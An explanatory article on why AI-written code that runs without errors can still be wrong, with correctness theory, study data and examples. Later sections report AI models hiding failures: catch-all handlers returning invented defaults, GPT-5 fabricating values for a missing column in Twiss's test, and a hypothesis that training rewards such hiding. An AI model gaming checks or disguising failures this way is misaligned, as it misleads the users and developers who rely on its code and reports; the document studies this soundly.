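# Runtime-error-free code and correct code: what AI coding tools do and do not guarantee

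## What runtime errors are and what correct code means

A program is correct if it does what its specification requires on every input the specification allows. A specification is a description of what the program must do, such as a set of formulas, a page of requirements or a single sentence typed to an AI model. A runtime error is a fault that stops a program while it runs or raises an exception, which signals that normal execution cannot continue. In many programming languages, dividing by zero causes a runtime error, as does reading the eleventh item of a ten-item list.

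Code without runtime errors can still be incorrect. It may finish on every input without showing any message and return a wrong number each time. A run that ends normally but gives a result that violates the specification is a silent failure. Programmers have always had to deal with silent failures, but they matter more in AI-written code. A coding agent (an AI system that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises) gets an error message from a crash but not from a silent failure, and many people who build software with such agents never read the code.

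A small program shows the difference. Suppose a shop's website needs a function that averages a product's customer ratings. The input is a list of whole numbers from 1 to 5. The specification requires only that the function return the arithmetic mean of the ratings, or the text "no rating" if the list is empty because nobody has rated the product.

### Four ways to fail

In *Unreliable in Practice*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) distinguish several ways a program can fail: it might not compile, or it might raise an error while running, use too much time or memory, or give a wrong output.

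A compile failure happens before a program runs. The compiler, which translates program text into instructions for the machine, rejects text that breaks the rules of the language. Nogueira and colleagues collected faulty programs that AI models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust. The most common causes of compile failure were two simple mistakes, leaving out the line that loads a library and supplying a value of the wrong type.

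The line between compile failures and runtime errors depends on the language. In the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* chapter, a missing colon is a syntax error, which Python reports before it executes the statement, while an undefined name is an exception, which appears only during execution. So if someone types "rating" for "ratings" in the ratings function, a Java compiler rejects the program, but Python runs it until it reaches the misspelt word, then stops with an error. If the line is rarely used, that may take months. Nogueira and colleagues left interpreted languages such as Python out of their study for this reason.

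Their list of runtime errors has fifteen named causes, including division by zero, an index outside a list's range, a reference that points to nothing, exhausted memory, and a function that calls itself endlessly. The obvious way to write the ratings function, sum divided by length, divides by zero when the list is empty. Whether that causes a runtime error depends on the type of number. CERT's *Ensure that division and remainder operations do not result in divide-by-zero errors*, a secure-coding rule for Java, requires a check for zero before any division of whole numbers but exempts floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions. When a Java program divides the whole number 0 by 0, it stops with an exception. With floating-point zeros, it continues and returns a special value meaning "not a number". An unrated product can therefore crash the Java version of the function or make it fail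 silently, depending on the type of one variable. The whole-number version can also return wrong averages, because Java drops the fraction and computes 9 divided by 2 as 4.

A program can also start normally but run too long. For example, a function that adds up a list of ratings in a loop but never moves on to the next item will run until somebody stops it. Nobody can tell just by watching a program run whether it would eventually finish, and no general method can determine this for every program. In practice, people set a time limit and count a program that exceeds it as having failed.

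The remaining case is a program that compiles and finishes in good time but returns a wrong result. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than fifteen applications with five AI coding tools, in tests that ran up to November 2025, and catalogued what broke. One of its examples is a shop that gives 10% off the whole cart when the order exceeds $40. The faulty code instead takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. For items at $30, $20 and $10, the customer should pay $54, but the faulty code charges $60. For a single item at $50, both calculations give $45, so a test with one item would not reveal the error.

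### Four versions of the ratings function

Here are four attempts at the function in Python, where `sum` adds up a list and `len` counts its items.

```python
def average_a(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)

def average_b(ratings):
    try:
        return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        return 0

def average_c(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / (len(ratings) + 1)

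def average_d(ratings):
    if len(ratings) == 0:
        return "no rating"
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Version A, the obvious one, crashes on the empty list. In Version B, when the division raises an exception, Python skips the rest of the `try` block and runs the `except` block, which returns 0. Version C avoids the division by zero by adding one to the length. Version D checks for the empty list first and meets the specification.

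There are 156 lists of at most three ratings (one empty, 5 of length one, 25 of length two and 125 of length three), few enough to count every case.

| Version | Empty list | [1] | [4, 5] | Crashes, of 156 lists | Right results, of 156 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | crash | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 155 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 155 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | "no rating" | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 156 |

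Ranking these versions by crashes alone puts A alone in last place and ties C with the correct program for first, yet C is never right. For n ratings that add up to S, C returns S/(n+1), which is always smaller than the correct average, S/n, because S is at least 1. For the empty list, C returns 0 where the specification requires "no rating". A is right on every list except the empty one, so C cannot be right more often than A on any mix of inputs. A's worst case is a shop where nobody has rated anything, and C fails on every product there too.

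C's error also shrinks as the list grows. The result is a third too low with two ratings, about 9% too low with ten, and about 1% too low with a hundred. A product with a hundred ratings and a true average of 4.5 gets 4.455, which appears as 4.5 on a page that rounds to one decimal place. A developer who checks the shop's best-selling products by eye will find nothing wrong.

B is harder to judge. It is right exactly as often as A, and a shop might well prefer a page that loads to one that crashes. But the rest of the website treats B's 0 like any other rating. If the site sorts products by rating, every new product drops to the bottom, below products that customers hated, and no error message shows the cause.

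### Partial and total correctness

The theory of program correctness has exact terms for the difference between runtime-error-free code and correct code. The usual notation goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which uses P {Q} R to connect a precondition P, a program Q and a description R of the result. The formula means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. Hoare added the condition "provided that the program successfully terminates", which a program fails to meet if it loops endlessly or exceeds a limit of the machine, such as its storage or the largest number it can represent.

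*Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1973) distinguishes partial from total correctness. A program is partially correct if it produces correct results whenever it terminates, and totally correct if it also always terminates. Both definitions apply to the inputs that the precondition allows.

Hoare gave the example of a short program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It subtracts y from x until the remainder is smaller than y, and counts the subtractions. Hoare proved that if the program ends, the quotient times y plus the remainder equals x, and the remainder is smaller than y. The proof is sound, but if y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing, so the remainder never falls below y and the program runs forever. Hoare therefore called the proved property necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

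In the ratings example, if a crash counts as a failure to terminate successfully, D is totally correct, except on lists too long for the computer's memory. A is partially correct because every result it gives is right, though it gives none for the empty list. B and C are not even partially correct, since each returns a number where the specification forbids one. Changing A to B therefore removes the only runtime error, but it also removes the guarantee that every number the function returns is a true average.

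Partial correctness is a weak guarantee on its own. A function that raises an exception on every input is partially correct, because it never returns a wrong result, but it is useless. The value of the guarantee depends on how often the program finishes and on what happens to the rest of the system when it does not.

Correctness depends on the precondition as well as the program. Suppose the website calls the function only for products that have at least one rating, and the specification includes that as a precondition. Version A is then totally correct as it stands. If someone later calls it from a new page that also lists unrated products, it becomes incorrect, even though its code has not changed. Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, so the program text alone is not enough to establish it. For Hoare, the most important property of a program was "whether it accomplishes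 the intentions of its user", but a correct program can fail to do this because its specification can misstate those intentions. If the shop's owner wanted recent ratings to count for more, version D is correct but does not do what the owner wanted.

### Why a crash is easier to detect than a wrong result

Testing a program requires an input and a way to judge the output. Whatever judges the output is called the oracle, and it can be an expected value, a second program known to be reliable, a rule, or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of distinguishing right behaviour from wrong as a bottleneck for automated testing. Software can generate millions of test inputs, but the automation tends to stop when the outputs have to be judged.

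Crashes are the exception. Barr and colleagues call a crash detector an implicit oracle because it relies on general knowledge that applies to nearly all programs. Anyone can see that version A stops with an error on the empty list, even without knowing what a rating is or what the shop wants. Fuzzing works for this reason. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program random inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer that tried random lists of ratings would report A as soon as it produced an empty list, but it could run for a year on B and C without reporting anything.

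Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with a perfect one that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. For the ratings function, a detector that accepts any run that does not crash is complete, because it never rejects a right answer. But it is far from sound, because it accepts all 156 of C's wrong answers.

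Recognising that 3 is the wrong answer for [4, 5] requires knowing what the function is for, though partial knowledge can be enough. Barr and colleagues describe partial oracles, which can judge some cases without the exact answer. For example, an average of ratings must lie between 1 and 5. This rule catches B's 0 for the empty list and C's 0.5 for [1], but not C's 3 for [4, 5]. Another rule is that if every rating in a list is duplicated, the average must stay the same. C returns 3 for [4, 5] but 3.6 for [4, 5, 4, 5], and it breaks this rule on every other non-empty list too. B passes because doubling an empty list leaves it empty. A function that always returned 3 would also pass. Writing either rule still requires knowing what an average is.

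When no written rule defines the correct output, a person has to judge it. Pastore, Mariani and Fraser observe in *CrowdOracles* that test oracles, which determine whether a program's output is correct, need some form of human input except when checking generic properties such as not crashing. They proposed giving the judging to large numbers of paid online workers. This proved feasible, but Barr and colleagues report that the workers needed enough documentation to determine which outputs were correct. Without a specification, people have much the same difficulty as a fuzzer in recognizing wrong output.

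The same difference affects research on AI-written code. Nogueira and colleagues restricted their analysis to compile failures and runtime errors because those come with diagnostic messages, while analyzing a wrong output requires reasoning about what the program was meant to do. They analyzed 86,726 faulty programs, which they say is the largest analysis of its kind, but the restriction excluded programs whose only fault was a wrong answer. Finding out how often AI models produce such programs requires a separate measurement that is harder to make.

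Detecting a crash is also much easier than explaining it. Two experts independently assigned causes to 300 of the runtime errors in that corpus. They could see the code, the error message and the input that triggered the error. Their agreement was about 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When correct code raises an error

An exception is not always a sign of a fault. Python's ready-made function for averages raises a StatisticsError if the data are empty, according to the Python documentation's *statistics* page. Cafiero (2025), in *Exceptions*, gives the message as "mean requires at least one data point". The function is therefore correct when it raises this error and would be incorrect if it returned 0.

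The database system PostgreSQL follows a third convention. Its summary functions, except for counting, return null, a marker for a missing value, when they are given no rows. According to the documentation, even a sum over no rows is null, "not zero as one might expect".

Version D would be the faulty one under the specification of Python's own function, because it returns text where it should raise an exception. Version A would come close to meeting that specification, but the exception it raises on the empty list is the wrong type, so a caller written to handle StatisticsError would not catch it.

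Deliberate errors matter most for bad input. If a customer or a faulty form enters an impossible rating and D receives [4, 50], it returns 27. This doesn't violate the shop's specification, because ratings run from 1 to 5 and the list is not an allowed input. Suppose the shop now also requires the function to refuse any list with a rating outside that range. A correct version would need to check the ratings and use Python's `raise` statement, which, according to the Python documentation, lets a programmer force a chosen exception to occur. That exception would be the right behaviour for [4, 50], and D would fail silently by returning 27 without an error. A tester who counted every exception as a defect would mark down the correct version and pass D.

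## How often AI-written code crashes and how often it runs but is wrong

To count wrong answers, researchers need a way to check the output for every task, so they mostly use programming-contest problems, which come with test inputs and the correct outputs. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) gave 1,651 such problems to six AI models. Each model wrote five programs per problem in each of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust). The researchers ran every program on three to ten tests and stopped any run that took more than three times as long as the slowest human solution.

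These are the results for Python, in per cent. The last column divides the right outputs by all outputs, right or wrong.

| Model | Right output | Wrong output | Timeout | Runtime error | Right, where there was an output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 75 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 57 | 18 | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44 | 37 | 11 | 8 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | 41 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 55 |
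| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 34 | 10 | 17 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36 | 38 | 12 | 13 | 49 |

GPT-4.1-mini's programs had no runtime error in 98% of runs, but 5% of runs exceeded the time limit, so 93% produced an output. The output was correct in 70% of all runs, or about 75% of those that produced one. A user who trusted every answer that appeared without an error message would have been misled about one time in four.

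To get these percentages, the researchers worked out what fraction of each program's tests ended in each way, then averaged over the five programs and over all the problems. A program that passes eight of its ten tests and crashes on the other two adds 0.8 to the right outputs and 0.2 to the runtime errors. A program that does not compile counts as a compile failure on all its tests.

The share of programs that pass every test is lower than the share of test runs that pass, because a wrong program usually passes some of its tests. Nogueira and colleagues also report how often a single program passed every test at each of four levels of difficulty. Weighting each level by its number of problems gives about 59% for GPT-4.1-mini over the five languages, compared with about 68% of test runs. On the hardest problems, its programs passed 37% of test runs, but only 20% of them passed all their tests.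 If the tests miss some faults, the share of correct programs could be below 20%.

The researchers also read about 30 failed programs of each kind. The compile failures and crashes had a few common causes, but the causes of wrong outputs were more varied. In one problem, two players take turns choosing dishes, each worth a known amount of happiness to each player, and both players try to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. One model's program ran without crashing but ranked the dishes by how much more the first player likes them than the second player does. Suppose dish X is worth 10 to both players, and dish Y is worth 5 to the first player and nothing to the second. The program picks Y, because 5 minus 0 is more than 10 minus 10, and the first player finishes 5 behind. Picking X would have put the first player 10 ahead, since taking a dish also denies it to the opponent. The correct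 ranking therefore adds the two values instead of subtracting them.

Another program had to decide whether √a + √b is less than √c. It computed the roots with floating-point numbers, which hold only a limited number of digits. This worked on ordinary inputs but failed on a test where the numbers were huge and the two sides almost equal.

### How difficulty, model and language change the mix

Nogueira and colleagues grouped the problems by the complexity of human solutions, a rough measure of difficulty. On the easiest 796 problems, 97% of GPT-4.1-mini's test runs produced an output, and 86% of those outputs were correct. On the hardest 74, 79% of runs produced an output, and 47% of those outputs were correct. Between the easiest and hardest groups, runtime errors rose from 1% to 4% of runs, compile failures from 2% to 10%, and wrong outputs from 14% to 42%. So programs for hard problems are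 less likely to produce an output, but the larger drop is in the share of outputs that are correct.

Larger models did better overall, though in different ways. The two commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, were right equally often when their Python programs finished. Gemini scored lower almost entirely because of timeouts. The timed-out programs that the researchers read often tried every possibility. One checked all N³ combinations of three numbers when a short calculation with remainders would have given the answer.

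Two of the Qwen models are the same size, but one had extra training on code. That training roughly halved runtime errors in Python, from 17% to 8%, and cut compile failures in C++ from 26% to 11%. Among runs that produced an output, the share with the right answer rose only from 53% to 54% in Python and stayed at about 52% in C++. The comparison is imperfect because the runs that produced an output differ between the two models. Still, it suggests that a model can get much better at writing code that runs without its answers becoming much more reliable.

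The choice of language made little difference for GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest model. In all five languages, 21% to 25% of its runs produced wrong outputs and 1% to 3% ended in runtime errors. The weaker models did worse in Rust, whose compiler enforces strict rules about types and about which part of a program may use a piece of memory. In Rust, 42% of Qwen2.5 14B's runs failed to compile. Wrong outputs fell to 17% of runs, half the Python figure, but right outputs also fell, from 38% to 24%. Of the outputs the programs produced, 59% were right in Rust and 53% in Python, so the compiler stopped many programs but did not filter out wrong answers very well.

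### How the same fault can be loud or silent

Suppose a program multiplies 50,000 by 50,000. The result, 2.5 billion, is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Programmers call this an integer overflow.

- Python has no such limit and gives the right number.
- Rust stops the program with an error in debug mode, the setting programmers use during development.
- Java carries on with −1,794,967,296.
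- C leaves the result undefined, and in practice a C program usually carries on with a wrong number.

A Rust program built for release also keeps running by default, so the same code can crash on the developer's machine and fail silently on the customer's.

The way languages handle overflow affects their runtime-error counts enough to distort comparisons between them. In *Unreliable in Practice*, Nogueira and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to label the causes of errors. On a sample of runtime errors, its labels matched those of human experts in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language. Overflow caused 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but only about 4% to 5% in C++, C and Java. One Rust program crashed because it raised a number to a power without checking whether the result would be too large. In Java, the same line would have passed a wrong value to the rest of the program.

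Rust had the most runtime errors in that study, with 5,700 compared with 4,051 for Java. Excluding overflow errors, Rust had fewer than Java (3,192 compared with 3,831), partly because fewer Rust programs compiled.

Java and Rust tend to raise an error when a program misjudges the format of its input. Such mistakes made up 26% of runtime errors in Java and 22% in Rust, but 1% in C and 4% in C++. The usual reading functions in C and C++ skip spaces and empty lines, so a program can keep running and use a misread value in its answer.

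Extra checking tools, like stricter languages, can turn silent errors into crashes. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) tested the older model GPT-4o on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that checks submissions automatically, and reports that 87.6% of the solutions passed and 48% of the rest had runtime errors. One likely reason for this high share of runtime errors is that LeetCode turns on Address Sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory outside its bounds. Without this tool, some of these programs would have kept running with whatever the memory contained. A low crash rate can therefore result from weak checks as well as from good code.

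### Repairing code from its error message

When a fault produces an error, a model can try to repair it. The faulty programs in *Unreliable in Practice* consist of 52,669 that did not compile and 34,057 that raised a runtime error on at least one test. For six of the seven models, the researchers ran the failed programs and gave the model up to two chances to revise. The model received the error message after a compile failure or runtime error, but after a wrong output it was told only that the code had failed the tests, without the input or the expected value.

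Nogueira and colleagues call a compile error *fixed* if the revised program passes all its tests, *partially fixed* if the error is gone but tests still fail, and *not fixed* if the error remains.

| Cause of compile failure | Not fixed | Partially fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import (a library the program never loads) | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Value of the wrong type | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
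| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| Variable with no starting value | 21.8% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Field or method that does not exist | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.3% |
| No public class (Java) | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Breach of memory-ownership rules (Rust) | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| Type lacks a required ability (Rust) | 18.1% | 69.0% | 13.0% |
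| Other | 12.2% | 78.2% | 9.6% |

A missing import is about the easiest mistake to correct, since it takes one added line. The models fixed it in 80% of cases, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed their tests.

A program also counts as partially fixed if it now fails for a different reason, including another compile error, so the other 68.0% can't all be assumed to be silent failures. Programs probably often failed for a different reason. When the PROBE study gave the same six models the same kind of feedback, compile failures in Rust fell by 8 percentage points from an average of about 23%, or roughly a third. They would have fallen much further if removing one error usually produced a program that compiled.

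The definitions for runtime errors are stricter. An error is *not fixed* if the revised program fails to compile or raises any runtime error, even a new one. It is *partially fixed* if the program runs but gives an incorrect output, and *fixed* if the program passes all tests. The middle column below therefore counts crashes that became wrong answers, and the last column gives these as a share of the programs that ran after revision.

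| Cause of runtime error | Not fixed | Partially fixed | Fixed | Wrong, of those that now ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | 65.2% | 27.5% | 7.3% | 79% |
| Out of memory | 70.6% | 24.4% | 5.0% | 83% |
| Undefined behaviour | 75.3% | 20.1% | 4.5% | 82% |
| Index out of range | 67.5% | 28.1% | 4.5% | 86% |
| Reference that points to nothing | 65.5% | 26.9% | 7.6% | 78% |
| Endless or too deep recursion | 62.5% | 33.9% | 3.6% | 90% |
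| Division by zero | 65.0% | 30.7% | 4.3% | 88% |
| Misread input | 64.8% | 25.4% | 9.9% | 72% |

The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for two causes, with 66.5% not fixed for memory and 58.9% for recursion. By either set of figures, most crashes remained after the feedback. When a model did stop a crash, the program usually ran but was wrong. For division by zero, there were seven such programs for every one that passed its tests. Version B of the ratings function, which returns 0 for an unrated product, would count as one of these wrong programs. As it shows, some of them may be wrong on only a few inputs.

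The simplest reason why removing an error so often exposes a wrong answer is that an early fault hides any later ones. A program has to compile before it can crash, and it has to finish before anyone can see its output. Programs with errors also come disproportionately from hard problems and weak models, where the method is more likely to be wrong as well.

Fixing a crash can also introduce a wrong answer. An error message shows where the program stopped, and the quickest way to get past that point may have little to do with the task. For example, a Java program might count the ways to climb a staircase in steps of one or two. The count for each stair is the sum of the counts for the two stairs below it, starting with one way to stand at the bottom. If the loop begins at stair 1, the program looks up stair −1 and crashes. Starting the loop at stair 2 stops the crash, but unless the count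 for stair 1 is also set, it stays at 0, and the program reports two ways to climb four stairs instead of five.

Nogueira and colleagues found signs of such local patching in the PROBE study. Feedback hardly changed how closely the programs resembled human solutions, because the edits were small, such as an added import. But it raised the share of passed test runs by about 5 percentage points on average. In Rust, compile failures fell by 8 points and runtime errors and timeouts by 1 point each, while correct outputs rose by 7 points and wrong outputs by 3. Including an example of the expected input and output in the prompt made almost no difference, probably because the prompt already described the format in detail.

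These results come from models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small enough to run on a single computer. The newest model in *Unreliable in Practice*, GPT-oss 120B, was not part of the feedback experiment, but its first attempts contained far fewer errors. In C++ it made 102 compile errors, one of them a missing import, compared with 347 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2,486 for Qwen2.5 14B. In Java it made 132 runtime errors, compared with 345 for GPT-4.1-mini and 924 for Qwen2.5 14B. Repair rates may have improved too. A coding agent that writes and runs its own tests also gets more information than an error message provides, as long as the tests are correct.

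Asking the models to reason step by step before writing the code reduced compile errors in C++ by about 12%, mostly by preventing missing imports, but barely changed the number of runtime errors in Java.

### From ChatGPT to the models of 2026

Wrong answers already outnumbered crashes in the first large studies of ChatGPT. In *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023) tested 4,066 Python and Java programs that ChatGPT had written for LeetCode exercises. Of these, 2,756 were correct, 1,082 gave wrong outputs and 177 had compile or runtime errors, so wrong outputs were about six times as common as errors.

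A second 2023 study, *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, compared ChatGPT's code for LeetCode exercises published before and after its training data ended in 2021. The share of accepted programs fell from 68% on the older exercises to 20% on the newer ones, while wrong answers rose from 17% to 58%. Compile and runtime errors together went from 13% to 16%, a statistically insignificant difference. Most of the code for the newer exercises still ran, but it usually failed to solve the problem. LeetCode gives one verdict per program and stops at the first failed test, so some programs marked "wrong answer" might also have crashed on a later test.

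A small experiment also suggests that models can write syntactically valid code even when they lack information about the task. In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) hid half the words in the middle of each task description from two models. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's success rate fell from 34.8% to 19.5%, but the share of its programs with valid syntax fell only from 95.9% to 90.9%. For CodeLlama 7B, success fell from 25.9% to 15.0% and valid syntax from 92.0% to 90.3%.

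Voronkova and colleagues also reported that logical errors made up about 78% of all incorrect code. They counted a program as logically wrong if it triggered an AssertionError, the exception Python raises when a test's check fails. The share ranged from 63% to 91% across five models and two sets of exercises. All five models are old and have only about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the 78% figure is weak evidence about current frontier models.

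Results vary more in newer studies. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) compares GPT-4o with a Claude model on contest problems. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) covers code for data analysis. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tests models including Gemini-3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on problems that AI agents had reworded to make them harder. Some of these problems have known fast solutions, and the rest are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly on every input. The table gives the breakdown of failures in per cent.

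| Study | Models and tasks | Wrong output | Compile or runtime error | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* | GPT-4o, contest problems | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* | Claude, contest problems | 70 | 30 | 1 |
| *DSEffi-Bench* | All models, data analysis | 60 | 37 | 2 |
| *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* | All models, problems with fast solutions | 47 | 23 | 30 |
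| *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* | All models, NP-complete problems | 33 | 44 | 23 |

Wrong outputs are the most common failure in every row but the last. Many of the crashes there have little to do with the difficulty of the problem. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, 46.5% of all crashes were syntax or indentation errors, caused by answers that broke off early or prose that ended up in the code. Another 27.1% came from misreading the input format. The Claude model's 31 compile errors arose similarly, because its long written reasoning disrupted the format of its answers. It had only 3 runtime errors. Running the program once would reveal most of these faults, so they matter less for an agent that runs its code than for a model with a single attempt.

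Weaker models still often produce code that fails before it runs. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) tested openly available code models in several programming languages and found that compile errors were the most common failure for every model. Stronger models had relatively fewer compile errors and relatively more runtime errors and wrong answers. The paper treats this shift as progress towards "more diagnosable" failures, which is fair for runtime errors but not for wrong answers.

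*VeriContest* (2026) reports a similar split on a harder task, writing programs together with machine-checked proofs. Smaller open models mostly failed on syntax, while frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, more often got past syntax but made semantic or proof errors. None of these studies breaks down the failures of the flagship models released in autumn 2026, so the current proportions for frontier models are uncertain.

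The gap between code that runs and code that is correct is widest for whole applications. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) measures how well models build complete web applications. With the five weakest models, 14.0% of the applications did not start. With the five strongest, every application started, but only 8.8% earned a full score and 12.8% scored zero. Most failures were missing or faulty features. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, missing features made up 58.5% of the faults in applications that started. For GPT-5.2-Codex, 30.3% of the faults concerned authorisation, the rules about what each user may see or do.

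## Code that hides its errors, and what coding agents miss in their own work

Almost any crash can be stopped without finding its cause. Suppose a shop's website needs to know how many units of a product are left in the warehouse, and an AI model writes this function:

```python
def units_in_stock(db, product):
    try:
        row = db.fetch_one("SELECT units FROM stock WHERE id = ?", product)
        return row["units"]
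    except Exception:
        log.warning("Stock lookup failed, using 0")
        return 0
```

The catch-all handler `except Exception` catches nearly every error the lookup can raise, such as a lost connection, a misspelt table name or a product with no entry. For any of these errors, the function returns 0, an invented default value.

But 0 is also the correct result when a product is sold out. If the connection drops for ten minutes, the website shows every product as sold out and customers leave. A program that reorders goods automatically may buy stock that the warehouse already holds. The warning goes to a log file that neither program reads. The 0 can mislead the developer too. If the table is really called `stocks`, the lookup fails every time, but the page still loads, so a test that checks only whether it loads will pass.

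Code can hide an error without an exception handler by using an invented default. In Python, `row.get("units", 0)` returns 0 whenever the `units` column is missing. Deleting a check can also hide an error. Suppose a shop's checkout code raises an exception when an order exceeds the stock, and a bug elsewhere triggers that exception during a test. Removing the check makes the test pass but lets the shop sell goods it doesn't have.

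Some fallbacks are sensible. If a page can't load its list of recommended products, leaving the list out is better than showing an error page. The stock function could retry the connection, or return a value such as `None` that callers can't mistake for a number of units.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working system of AI agents, describes how hidden errors can disable checks. One audit program counted only the checks that reported "fail". Checks that crashed reported "error", so the program ignored them and reported that every condition held. Later, 67 checks passed for months without testing anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong place, found none and ran an empty string. In a third case, an automated tool added a line to eight scripts but not the import that the line needed. The line raised an error in all eight, a handler caught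 it, and the scripts skipped their new validation step while every test passed.

### Why training might reward hidden errors

Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in October that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions". He blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model's many attempts at a task are scored and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. A second post showed a function that divides a by b with excessive precautions. Readers quoted one of its messages, "Division succeeded without known trauma". The example reads as a joke, but one programmer replied that recent models insert fake values so that a function can never fail.

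A small calculation shows how a grader could encourage this. Suppose the training tasks involve lookups like the one above, and in 20% of attempts the lookup fails because of a fault the model has not noticed. The grader gives 1 point if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. A program that raises an exception fails, but one that returns 0 fails only if a test checks the number. Suppose a quarter of the tasks have such a test.

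| What the program does if the lookup fails | Score when the lookup works (80%) | Average score when it fails (20%) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an exception | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Returns 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

If a share q of the tasks check the number, returning 0 scores an average of 0.20 × (1 − q) points more than raising the exception. Better tests shrink this advantage, but even perfect tests only reduce it to zero. For the exception to score higher, the grader must score a wrong number below a crash. If it deducts p points for each wrong number it detects, the exception scores higher on average once p is greater than (1 − q)/q. If a quarter of the tasks check the number, the penalty must exceed 3 points, three times the reward for success. If nine in ten check it, 0.12 points is enough.

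This shows that such a grader would favour hidden errors, but outsiders mostly don't know how AI companies score code during training. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes a similar cause, the "reward-shaped failure hypothesis", in which human raters penalise a visible crash more heavily than a plausible wrong result. Parris infers this from patterns in finished code and suggests testing it directly by giving a model the same tasks before and after training on human feedback. Without that experiment, the cause remains a reasonable guess. Models could also have learned to hide errors from human programmers, who write many catch-all handlers.

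### A test with a missing column

In January 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a test by Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that makes risk models for lenders. Twiss wrote a short Python program to load a table and add 1 to each value in a column called `index_value`. The table had no such column, so the program stopped with an error. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked them to fix the error and reply with finished code and no commentary. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so a good reply would point out that the column was missing, or at least help the user discover it.

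- GPT-4 never invented data. Three of its replies explained that the column was probably missing, six contained code that would report the problem, and one repeated the original program.
- GPT-4.1 printed the table's column names in nine of the ten trials, so that the user could check them.
- GPT-5 used the row number in place of the missing column every time. The program ran and filled the new column with meaningless values.

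Twiss reported a similar trend from older to newer Claude models.

Ten trials per model is a small number, but the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is too large to be luck. If the two were equally likely to invent data, a split of none against ten would occur about once in 90,000 times. A bigger weakness is the use of a single task, which can't show how often GPT-5 hides errors in ordinary work, where most problems have a solution. The missing column was also called `index_value`, and because tables in Python's usual data library have a row index, the user might have meant the row number. A missing column called `revenue` would have been a fairer test.

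The instruction to return only code may also have discouraged an honest answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports experiments with agents that received faulty data from online services. Even after a warning about the data, the agents gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%. So GPT-5 might have done much better if Twiss had allowed it to say that the task was impossible. However, the instruction alone doesn't explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which received the same instruction. Even an answer that contains only code can report a problem by raising an exception.

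### How AI-written and human-written files compare

Parris's tool, AIRA, scans code for patterns that can hide a failure. One example is a function that tries to save data, catches the error if saving fails, and reports "ok" either way. The scanner uses fixed rules and no AI model. In the largest comparison, Parris scanned 955 files attributed to coding agents and 955 attributed to people. The two groups had the same mix of languages and similar file sizes, and Parris took at most four human files from any one project. The scanner found 415 serious problems in the AI files and 231 in the human ones.

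| Language | Serious findings per AI file | Serious findings per human file | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

Exception handling showed the clearest difference, with 263 failed checks in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The counts were 33 and 35 for scattered fallbacks, and 30 and 32 for return values that don't distinguish an empty result from a failure. AIRA supports the complaint about catch-all handlers, but gives little support to the idea that AI models invent default values more often than people do.

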